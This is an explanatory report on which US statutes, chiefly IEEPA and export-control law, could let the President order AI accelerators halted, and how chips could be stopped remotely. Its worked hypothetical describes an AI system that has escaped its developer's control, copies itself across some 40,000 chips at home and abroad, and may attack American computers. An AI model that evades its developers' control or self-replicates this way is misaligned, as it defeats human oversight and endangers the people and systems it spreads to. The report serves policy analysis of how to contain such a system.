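# United States legal authorities for ordering an emergency halt of AI chips

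## What a halt order must achieve, and why the President needs a statute

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of these are multiplications of large grids of numbers, which the chip splits among thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. The most common kind of AI chip is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company NVIDIA is its largest seller. Large AI models need such chips to run at any useful speed, so anyone who can stop the chips can stop the model, even after its developer has lost control of it.

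A halt order is a legal command from the government to stop AI accelerators from working. No federal statute mentions such an order, though the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create an express power to issue one. In June 2026 an export order took two models from the AI developer Anthropic offline, but a President who wanted to halt chips today would have to find the power in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

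The memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys laws that might be used to track and license advanced AI models and the hardware behind them. Among the more promising are three: the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense; the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of civilian and dual-use goods; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President control property and transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. The memorandum ranks the war powers in the Communications Act lower and concludes that a full licensing regime would need new legislation. That conclusion does not settle whether one of these laws could support a halt, which would be much shorter than a licensing regime but much more severe while it lasted.

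### Four ways to stop a chip from a distance

The most direct way to halt an AI chip is to send it a message telling it to stop working. The chip maker signs this stop command with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its own memory, so it rejects forged commands. The government could therefore send a valid command only if the maker signed it or the government had the secret key. The command must also reach the chip, so a machine with no network connection would keep working.

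A chip under licence runs only while it holds a current permit from its maker, which might last a week. To halt the chip, the maker refuses to renew the permit. This is slower than a stop command, because each chip runs until its last permit expires, but it also stops chips that someone has hidden or disconnected.

The company that operates the data centre can also stop the programs on its machines, power down the servers or open a circuit breaker. The chips need no special feature for this, but it works only if the operator obeys the order and its staff can still use the control systems.

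Outsiders can cut a data centre's electricity or network connection. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so they may not stop at once when a power company disconnects them. Cutting the network connection contains a spreading program, but chips already running it can keep going. It also blocks any stop command that has not yet arrived, so a government able to use both would have to send the command before cutting the connection.

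### What chips on sale today allow

NVIDIA says its chips have neither a stop command nor a licence of this kind. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA denied having built any backdoor that would give anyone remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argues that such features should not exist. A built-in switch would be a single point of failure, it says, because anyone who stole or broke the control would gain power over every chip with the switch. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 National Security Agency project that offered strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found basic flaws in it.

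NVIDIA later told Reuters, more precisely, that no feature of its GPUs allows NVIDIA "or a remote actor" to disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. This rules out expiring licences as well as stop commands, since a maker that can let a chip's licence lapse can disable the chip by not renewing it. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to give these assurances, because foreign customers would hesitate to buy a chip that Washington could switch off. The assurances cover only NVIDIA's products, and AMD, Google and Amazon also make accelerators.

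In 2025 NVIDIA introduced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-centre owners monitor their GPUs. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the program on the customer's machines is read-only, so it collects data without changing the host's configuration. NVIDIA announced wider compliance measures on 30 November 2026, and part of the service is no longer optional. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must now install it, so that NVIDIA can verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Three days after the announcement, NVIDIA's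 chief executive described it to the Senate Banking Committee as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, and did not mention any way to switch chips off (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). In an emergency, Fleet Intelligence could help officials find chips, but the people who run the sites would still have to stop them.

Congress has not required a shut-off feature either. The nearest bill is the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would have to carry or be covered by a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Periodic audits of the customer's premises would count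 as a mechanism, so a chip could comply without any new circuit or code.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject a shut-off feature as firmly as NVIDIA does. The CAIS Action Fund's advocacy page, *The Chip Security Act*, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, and quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function. The clause is narrower than that claim because it leaves a maker free to build a switch voluntarily, and the committee's substitute text of March 2026 may have changed it. In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Act, while negotiations over the final text continued, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Separately, the Commerce Department said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries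 such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes those measures as limits on where chips may go and does not mention a shut-off feature.

### Forbidding, compelling and taking control

A legal order can forbid an act, such as renewing a licence or supplying a customer. It can also compel an act, such as signing the stop command or shutting down a building. Or the government can take control of the property and do the work through its own officers or through managers who answer to them.

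A statute that allows one of these does not automatically allow the others. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows how closely judges may read such a law. IEEPA lists nine verbs for what the President may do, among them "compel", "regulate" and "prohibit", and the Trump administration had used it to impose tariffs. One argument for the tariffs was that "regulate" falls between "compel" and "prohibit", and that a tariff is milder than either. The Court held that a tariff is a tax, different in kind from everything on the list, and that being milder did not bring it within the listed powers. The decision concerns taxes and does not settle the question of halt orders. Still, the same reasoning would make it harder for the government to argue that a power to forbid the use of a chip must include a power to make the manufacturer sign something.

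Whether the President needs the power to compel action, or only to prohibit it, depends on the technique used to halt the chips. If chips need a renewable licence to run, an order forbidding the maker to renew it is enough. If they are halted by a stop command, the government must either compel the maker to act or seize the key. Shutdown by the operator is harder to classify. A ban on using the machines leaves the operator little choice but to turn them off, so a court might treat it as either prohibition or compulsion. An order to a power company to stop supplying a site raises the same difficulty. NVIDIA's chips do not have licences of this kind, so a statute that authorises only prohibitions is less useful in practice than it would be if they did.

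### Why the President cannot act alone

The leading case on presidential orders without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for the armed forces and ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The government relied on the President's general constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supported the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

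Later courts have drawn mostly on a concurring opinion by Justice Jackson, which sorts presidential action into three categories according to what Congress has done:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its greatest, since he has his own authority and all that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
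3. The act conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress. The President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot override.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because three statutes already covered the seizure of private property and none of them fitted what Truman had done. A halt order without a statute would provoke the same dispute. The government's lawyers would argue that the order belongs in the second category because Congress has never addressed halting AI chips. The chips' owners would answer that Congress has passed detailed laws on emergencies, exports and industrial production, each with its own limits, and that an order outside those limits defies them. The owners have the stronger argument where a statute covers a similar situation but stops short of authorizing the halt, but the answer is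 much less certain where no statute comes close.

An emergency does not make up for a missing statute. Jackson observed that the framers knew what emergencies were and gave the President no general power to meet them. In *Learning Resources* the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Three of the six justices in the majority added that emergency laws are not exempt from the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. The tariff concession applies only imperfectly to a halt order, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress the taxing power and does not mention stopping machines. But Truman's seizure of the steel mills was not a tax matter either, and the Court ruled against him during the Korean War.

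### How a national emergency begins and ends

Some of the statutes that might support a halt can be used only during a national emergency, which the President declares under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act itself gives no power over chips or any other property, but a declaration makes available the powers that other statutes reserve for emergencies. Congress did not define "emergency", so the President initially decides whether one exists. Individual statutes may add their own tests. IEEPA, for example, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. Export control law and the DPA do not depend on a declaration.

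The President declares the emergency by proclamation, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He must specify which statutes he means to use, either in the proclamation or in an executive order that he also publishes and sends to Congress. Officials may not use a statute's emergency powers until he has specified that statute. The Act sets no waiting period and requires no vote, so the President can declare the emergency and issue the first order on the same day.

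An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President, within the 90 days before that date, publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. He may renew it any number of times, and successive Presidents have renewed the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The President can also end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by joint resolution. Each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on such a resolution, which needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of legislative veto in 1983, and Congress amended the Act in 1985. President Trump vetoed two resolutions against his border emergency in 2019, and Congress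 overrode neither veto. A company that wanted to end a halt within days would therefore go to court, since Congress would be unlikely to act in time and would probably need two-thirds of each house.

### A hypothetical emergency

In the hypothetical case used here, an AI system that a company developed in the United States is copying itself from machine to machine, and the company can no longer control it. No foreign actor is known to be behind it. The system is running on 40,000 accelerators, all from one American chip maker, and is still spreading.

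| Accelerators | Place | Owner | Who could stop them without a stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | United States | US company | The owner, or local power and network companies |
| 10,000 | Abroad | US company | The owner, through its staff abroad, or the host country's authorities |
| 5,000 | Abroad | Foreign company | The foreign owner, or the host country's authorities |

If every chip accepted a stop command that only the maker could sign, the government would need just one company to comply. That company is within reach of American courts, and the signal could easily cross borders. The legal problem is that the command would disable property belonging to third parties, some of it in countries whose governments may object.

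If the chips do not accept a stop command, as NVIDIA says of its own products, officials could not halt them all through a single order to the maker. The maker could in principle write new firmware with a stop function, but someone at each site would have to install it. Officials would have to deal with each operator, and for the 5,000 foreign-owned chips they would need help from the owner or the host government. If both US companies obeyed their orders, 35,000 accelerators would halt. The 5,000 foreign-owned chips, an eighth of the total, could keep running the system and spread copies of it elsewhere.

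### Five questions for every law

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, observe that lawmakers want kill switches for AI, but it is unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Stretching an older statute to cover a halt raises the same uncertainties, which five questions help identify.

1. What triggers the power? A statute may call for a declared emergency, a foreign threat, a war or only an official's finding. The worked case has no known foreign actor, so a law that depends on a foreign threat may fail at this point however grave the danger.
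2. Whom can the government order? The chip maker, the data-centre operator, the power company and the network company can each stop chips in a different way, and a law that binds exporters, for instance, may not bind an electric utility.
3. Which chips does the law reach? Ownership and place both matter, and so does what the chips are doing. NVIDIA's GPUs also sit in CT scanners and in systems that track air traffic by radar, so an order that named a whole product line could stop far more than the rogue system.
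4. What kind of command does it allow? With a stop command available, the government must be able to compel the maker to sign or to take control of the key. Without one, it must reach the operators.
5. How fast does the order bind, and under what penalty? Some orders take effect when the recipient gets a letter, while others require a published rule or a hearing. The penalty has to be heavy enough that a company facing large losses from a shutdown would rather obey first and sue afterwards, because a system that copies itself keeps spreading while the lawyers argue.

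## Emergency economic powers: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents use IEEPA more than any other emergency law. According to a count cited in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, IEEPA was the sole or primary statute in 65 of 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act. Most IEEPA orders impose sanctions, such as freezing a foreign government's bank accounts or forbidding Americans to trade with it.

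Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to give Presidents a narrower peacetime version of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The older law, as it stands in the United States Code, gives the President the power to "direct and compel" the "use" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Congress carried those words over into IEEPA, and they would probably be the legal basis for a command to a chip maker.

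### A threat from outside the United States

The President may use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Section 1701 of the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the threat to have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President must declare a national emergency over that threat and may use the powers only to deal with it, so using them against a new threat requires a new declaration.

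An AI system spreading out of control would easily count as an unusual and extraordinary threat, but its source is harder to determine. If a foreign intelligence service stole an American model and released it, the threat would come at least in substantial part from abroad. If an American company built the system and lost control of it in the United States, the ordinary meaning of "source" points to that country, because the threat began there.

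The government's best reply is that copies of the system are now running abroad. If a copy in a foreign data centre attacks American computers, those attacks come from outside the country, and the statute requires only that a substantial part of the threat come from abroad. President Obama set some precedent for defining a threat this way in 2015, when he declared an emergency over malicious cyber activities "originating from, or directed by persons located" outside the United States. An attack can originate from a foreign data centre even if no foreign person directs it.

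This argument limits the government, because if the threat consists of the copies abroad, the President can act against chips at home only as a way of dealing with those copies. He could say that new copies keep spreading abroad from domestic chips. The chips' owners would answer that he has cause and effect backwards, since the foreign copies exist only because of the American ones.

Courts seldom reject a President's finding that an emergency exists. In the tariff litigation, the government argued that judges could not review the declaration, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that point. In 2025 the Court of International Trade looked more strictly at whether a measure addresses the threat it is meant to counter. It held that tariffs on ordinary goods did not "deal with" drug trafficking, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. A halt order would pass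 that test more easily, since it acts directly on the danger. The finding that the threat has a foreign source would be easier to challenge, especially if no copy of the AI had yet left the country.

### Nine verbs and twelve acts

Section 1702 lets the President investigate, block (while an investigation is under way), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit certain acts involving property. Those acts are acquiring, holding, withholding, using, transferring, withdrawing, transporting, importing, exporting or dealing in the property, exercising a right, power or privilege over it, and engaging in transactions involving it.

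An order under the Act applies a power, such as "prohibit", to an act involving property, such as its "use". A foreign country or one of its nationals must have an interest in the property, and either the property or the person who receives the order must be subject to United States jurisdiction. Because jurisdiction over the person is enough, the President can give an American company orders about such property overseas.

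Each way of stopping a chip fits these lists differently.

| Step towards a halt | Closest words in section 1702 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops running the chips | Prohibit, use | A foreigner must have an interest in the chips |
| A cloud company cuts off a foreign customer | Prohibit, transactions | Other programs on the same machines keep running |
| The maker stops renewing a chip's licence | Prohibit, dealing in | NVIDIA says its chips have no such licence |
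| The maker signs and sends a stop command | Direct and compel, exercising a power | The words may cover only legal powers |
| The maker writes new firmware with a stop function | Direct and compel, with no close match among the acts | The list does not mention designing or making anything |

In 2001, Congress gave the President the power to block, or freeze, property while officials are still investigating. This could be useful in the first hours of an emergency, but the foreign-interest requirement still applies.

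### Compelling a stop command

An order that forbids an operator to use its chips fits the text of section 1702 well. An order to send a stop command would have to rely on the words "direct and compel", which seem to pair most naturally with "use"; that is, the President would compel the chip maker to use its secret key. But the key belongs to an American company, and if no foreigner has an interest in it, section 1702 does not cover an order to use it.

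The government would have a stronger argument if it treated the chip as the property. Sending a chip a stop command might be "exercising any right, power, or privilege" with respect to it, though it is hardly "using" the chip. A maker that holds the only key the chip accepts has power over the chip in the everyday sense. On this reading, the President could compel the maker to exercise that power over any chip in which a foreigner has an interest.

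A court might read "power" more narrowly. The word appears between "right" and "privilege", so it may refer to legal powers, such as the power to sell an asset or vote a share. The majority in *Learning Resources* likewise interpreted "regulate" in light of the words around it. Under that reading, a maker that has sold a chip outright may have no legal power over it, only the technical means to disable it.

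President Carter set a precedent for using IEEPA to compel companies to act. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran, he ordered banks holding Iranian assets to transfer them to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Supreme Court held in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) that IEEPA authorized the transfers. It also upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, although it found no authority for that in IEEPA's text (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

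The transfers of Iranian assets show that IEEPA can require an American company to act against its wishes. But the banks already held those assets and only had to hand them over, while a chip maker would have to disable a machine in somebody else's building. IEEPA's text can be read to allow such an order where a foreigner owns the chip, though to uphold it a court would have to go further than the Supreme Court did in 1981.

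The government could not avoid the problem by confiscating an American chip maker's signing key, even in wartime. IEEPA generally lets the President freeze property but not take ownership of it. He may confiscate property only when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it, and only from foreigners who he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds frozen in the United States.

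### Who counts as having a foreign interest

The statute requires that a foreigner have "any interest" in the property, and courts have read that phrase broadly in sanctions cases. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court allowed the government to freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity had legal title to its money, but the court held that it was enough for a foreigner to have a beneficial interest, which is a claim to benefit from property that someone else formally owns. Another appeals court took a similar view in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a case about an American charity and Hamas.

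Foreign customers offer the most promising basis for using the Act to reach chips in American data centres. A foreign company that has reserved a particular group of machines for a year has an interest in them similar to a tenant's. A customer that rents computing by the hour has a weaker link. The cloud company runs that customer's work on whatever chips are free, so the customer arguably has an interest in the service but not in any particular chip. A company that trains models only for itself, on its own chips, may have no foreign customers.

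Foreign shareholders are a weaker basis for finding the foreign interest in property that IEEPA requires. Almost every large listed company has some, so if a few foreign shares were enough, the requirement would exclude hardly any of these companies. Counting those shares as an interest in the company's property would also conflict with a basic rule of company law, applied by the Supreme Court in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), that a shareholder does not own the corporation's assets. A court might still find a foreign interest if a foreign parent owned the whole company and controlled how it used its machines.

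Foreign components are an even weaker basis for using the Act. A Taiwanese factory that made a chip normally has no further claim on it once the buyer has taken delivery and paid. An unpaid loan, a foreign-owned software licence or a continuing service contract could leave a foreign party with an interest. Officials would have to identify such an interest for each group of machines, and a list of where the parts came from would not show one.

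IEEPA can help officials look for the machines a rogue AI system is running on. The President may require any person to provide complete information under oath about foreign interests in property, and to produce contracts and records. Officials could use this power to order cloud companies to disclose which machines foreign customers had reserved. But the companies would need time to answer, and the rogue system would keep spreading while they did.

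### *Learning Resources* and a halt order

Seven justices wrote opinions in *Learning Resources*, which the Court decided on 20 February 2026. In the binding part, six justices held that IEEPA's power to "regulate … importation" does not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for them that the Court was not trying to define the full extent of that power, and the case did not require it to decide what the President may compel.

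In the passage that matters most for a halt, the same six justices wrote that each of the nine verbs authorizes a distinct action in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Government lawyers would quote this to defend a halt. A chip maker that sells around the world is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, and if each verb authorizes something distinct, "compel" must add something to "regulate". A halt also raises no revenue, and raising revenue was the feature that set tariffs apart from everything else on the list.

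The owners would quote the same sentence, because an American data centre that serves American customers is not engaged in foreign commerce. The Court's examples are about trade and payments. President Clinton blocked diamond imports from an insurgent regime in Sierra Leone in one order, and prohibited transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process in another. Neither order shut down an American company's machines. The passage is only a step in an argument about taxes, so lower courts need not treat it as a complete account of what the statute's verbs allow.

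Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. They found no clear authorization for tariffs of unlimited size and duration, and noted that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's roughly 50 years. They also considered the money involved; in earlier major questions cases, the Court had rejected a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and an eviction ban with an economic impact of nearly $50 billion.

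A halt order would share some of these features. Stopping American computers would be a new use of IEEPA that Congress never mentioned. The cost would depend heavily on the order's scope. If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, stopping 40,000 of them for a week would cost about $13.4 million in lost rent, far below the sums in those cases. The cost of stopping every AI chip in the country would be much closer to those sums.

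The other justices make the outcome hard to predict. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, used ordinary statutory interpretation to reach the same result on tariffs and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Gorsuch pointed out that members of this group had read other emergency statutes broadly, including in dissents that would have upheld the eviction ban and a vaccine mandate. They might read "direct and compel" broadly too.

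Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought that IEEPA clearly authorized the tariffs and that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. That reasoning would help a President who wanted to halt foreign-owned chips, but it would help much less with American-owned chips in the United States, because Kavanaugh has applied the doctrine in domestic cases. The government would therefore be safest with a narrow order aimed at chips with a strong foreign connection.

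### Communications and information

Section 1702 also bars the President from using IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" personal communications that transfer nothing of value. He may not use it to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials" such as films, photographs and news feeds, in any format or medium. Other exceptions protect humanitarian donations and ordinary travel.

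In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then prohibited other companies from supporting the apps, for example by offering them for download or hosting their data. The government argued that the prohibitions restricted business dealings, not speech.

On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads. He held that TikTok's users probably exchanged both informational materials and personal communications, and that the government was at least indirectly regulating those exchanges. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked a wider set of TikTok restrictions in a suit brought by three people who made videos for the app. She relied on the exception for informational materials. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December.

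On 19 September, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban because it raised serious questions under the First Amendment. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, and she thought the government could have tried something narrower, such as removing the app from official devices. President Biden withdrew the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided how far IEEPA's exceptions reach. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but Congress had written that law for this purpose, and IEEPA's exceptions did not apply to it.

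A halt order could run into the same exceptions. People in other countries use AI chips to answer questions, translate letters and generate pictures, and shutting off the chips would cut off all of this. The TikTok rulings suggest that the government could not avoid the exceptions by directing its order at the hardware. It would have a stronger argument if the order covered only machines that the rogue system had taken over, because the order would then target what the system was doing to other computers. Stopping a chatbot that was working normally in the same building would be harder to defend.

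The government could also argue that the exceptions do not cover an order compelling a stop command, because they limit the authority to "regulate or prohibit" and do not mention "direct and compel". This argument seems strained, since the exceptions also cover indirect restrictions, and a compelled shutdown would stop communications just as a ban would.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers it unclear whether sending an AI model's weights abroad is an export of informational materials. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) The exception for informational materials does not protect certain exports that the government controls under other laws, but in 2018 Congress repealed the export provisions that the exception cites, according to notes to the United States Code's *Presidential authorities* section.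 Courts would have to decide whether the controls that replaced them also limit the exception.

### From banning suppliers to disconnecting equipment

Presidents have applied IEEPA to technology in several stages, and the latest order comes close to a halt. In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, on the supply chain for information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries when the risk of sabotage or catastrophic damage is too great (Massey 2025, *AI Foundation Models and National Security*). The department's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The order treats the "use" of technology as a transaction, so the department can block more than new purchases.

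The department used these powers in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales in the United States on 20 July and stop sending updates to existing customers on 29 September. Customers could lawfully keep the program, but it would become much less useful, because antivirus software without updates soon fails to recognize new attacks. Cutting off updates would do little in an AI emergency, because a chip keeps calculating without them. Kaspersky's customers also had more than three months to find a replacement.

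Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also allowed the department to restrict accounts linked to foreign people or countries involved in malicious cyber activity. In January 2024 the department proposed such rules, with an added duty to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. That duty came from a Biden order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation left Order 13984 in place. Such rules would show officials where foreign customers were renting chips and let them close the accounts, but would not stop a rogue system running in the cloud company's own account.

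The nearest model for a halt is Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 26 August 2026). The bulk-power system consists of power stations and high-voltage lines, and Trump found that foreign suppliers could build hidden ways into its equipment. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order greatly expands one he issued in 2020. It bars specified new purchases. It also lets the Secretary of Energy set conditions on the continued use of equipment already in place, and require owners to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove it.

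The executive branch now reads IEEPA as letting it order an American company to turn off a machine that the company owns and operates in the United States, which is most of what a halt order to a data centre would do. The bulk-power order does not cover AI chips, though. It targets equipment from suppliers linked to particular foreign governments, and King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) names China, Iran and Russia among the countries affected. A President could write a similar order for AI chips, but would need a foreign threat that applied to chips from an American maker.

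Order 14420 may also claim more than IEEPA allows. Its ban on new purchases applies only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property, and the White House counts an interest in a supply contract. The clause on installed equipment omits this condition and refers only to "foreign manufactured or operated" equipment. A utility that bought and paid for a Chinese transformer years ago could argue that no foreigner still has an interest in it. If a court agreed, the President would lose much of the precedent he needed to halt chips.

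The order also works too slowly for an emergency halt. It gives the Energy Department 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish any rules it needs. Before requiring a disconnection, the Secretary must consider reliability, safety and the supply of secure replacements, and he may phase in compliance. IEEPA does not require these delays, so a President could leave them out of another order.

### IEEPA in the worked case

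The worked case has no known foreign actor, so the President would have to declare an emergency over the copies abroad, which are on 15,000 of the 40,000 chips (37.5 per cent). A court might accept those copies as a "substantial part" of the threat, particularly if they were attacking American computers. The declaration would be much weaker if they were merely running.

| Accelerators | Foreign interest | Order that IEEPA could best support | Legal strength |
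|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 abroad, foreign owner | Clear | Compel the American maker to send a stop command | Plausible, but untested |
| 10,000 abroad, US owner | Possible, through a foreign subsidiary, landlord or customer | Forbid the owner to keep using the chips | Moderate where officials can show the interest |
| 25,000 in the United States, US owner | Only where foreigners have rights in particular chips | Forbid the owner to keep using those chips | Weak for most of them |

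IEEPA is strongest for the 5,000 foreign-owned chips, but if those chips do not accept a stop command, the American maker cannot stop them remotely. The foreign owner could shut them down, but it is probably outside American jurisdiction. The President could threaten the owner with sanctions, which might work, though perhaps not within hours.

The 25,000 chips in the United States would be easy to turn off, since they belong to an American company whose staff could do it, but they lack the foreign interest that section 1702 requires. If foreign customers had reserved 4,000 of them, an order under section 1702 would leave the other 21,000 running. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes using IEEPA to put safety conditions on American AI companies' foreign sales, but those conditions would not shut down chips that an American owner was using itself.

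The President could act quickly under IEEPA. It requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately afterwards, but he does not need to wait for a reply. A company that obeyed an order in good faith would be protected from lawsuits.

The Act sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustments for inflation. A company earning $2 an hour from each of 25,000 chips would make $250,000 in five hours, so it might accept a penalty of that size to keep operating. Criminal penalties are a stronger reason to obey. A person who wilfully violates an order can face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to keep a data centre running for another day.

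If investigators then found that a foreign government had sabotaged the system and caused its escape, the finding would largely settle the question of a foreign source. It might also allow the President to confiscate the saboteurs' property, if the sabotage counted as an attack on the United States. It would still not give any foreigner an interest in the 21,000 remaining chips.

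## Export controls: stopping chips by withholding licences, updates and support

Export control law applies when a chip, or something it needs to run, crosses a border or changes hands abroad, whether or not a foreigner has an interest in the chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the executive branch standing authority over such transfers. BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which already restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries.

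BIS's main power under the EAR is to require a licence and then deny it. BIS can therefore stop a chip from working only if the chip depends on something BIS can withhold.

### What the regulations govern

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the items the regulations cover, including everything located in the United States, everything of American origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods. A server built abroad with controlled American chips is usually covered if those chips make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries.

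Factories in Taiwan make many AI chips, including NVIDIA's, and a chip can go from there to a customer in Europe without entering the United States. The EAR can still apply to it under the foreign-direct-product rules, which cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Whether an item covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

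The regulations apply mainly to four kinds of act:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.
- A release reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. It counts as an export even if it happens in an American office, and lawyers then call it a "deemed export".

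A company that runs its own chips in Virginia does none of these things. The chips do not move, and the rule on in-country transfers covers only foreign countries. The EAR also expressly exclude shipments between American states and transfers of software from one American to another. Employing a foreign engineer who only runs programs does not change this, because using a chip does not by itself reveal its design or source code. BIS has jurisdiction over the 25,000 domestic chips in the worked case, but the owner's ordinary use of them needs no licence.

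### Letters and new rules

The fastest tool is the "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for specified exports or transfers. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS sent one to NVIDIA on 26 August 2022, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, and the company immediately needed a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. For foreign-made items, either of two senior officials can give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

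The notice must be based on a ground in the regulations. For the June 2026 order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department used the ground of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Other grounds concern missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI system that has escaped without a foreign actor's involvement does not fit these grounds well. Officials could say that a foreign intelligence service might capture the system's copies abroad, but that risk would be a side effect of the emergency that prompted the order.

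Section 4817 of title 50, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The section does not depend on a particular foreign user. The EAR have a holding category for items under temporary control while officials decide how to classify them, and Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use it for AI models. The category would add little for advanced AI chips, which are already on the control list.

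For chips, BIS could amend the existing rules. In October 2023 it extended its controls to two chips that NVIDIA had redesigned for the Chinese market, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the rule took effect within days. Such a rule can cover every exporter at once, and ECRA exempts it from most of the ordinary procedures for making and reviewing regulations.

### Suspended licences and denial orders

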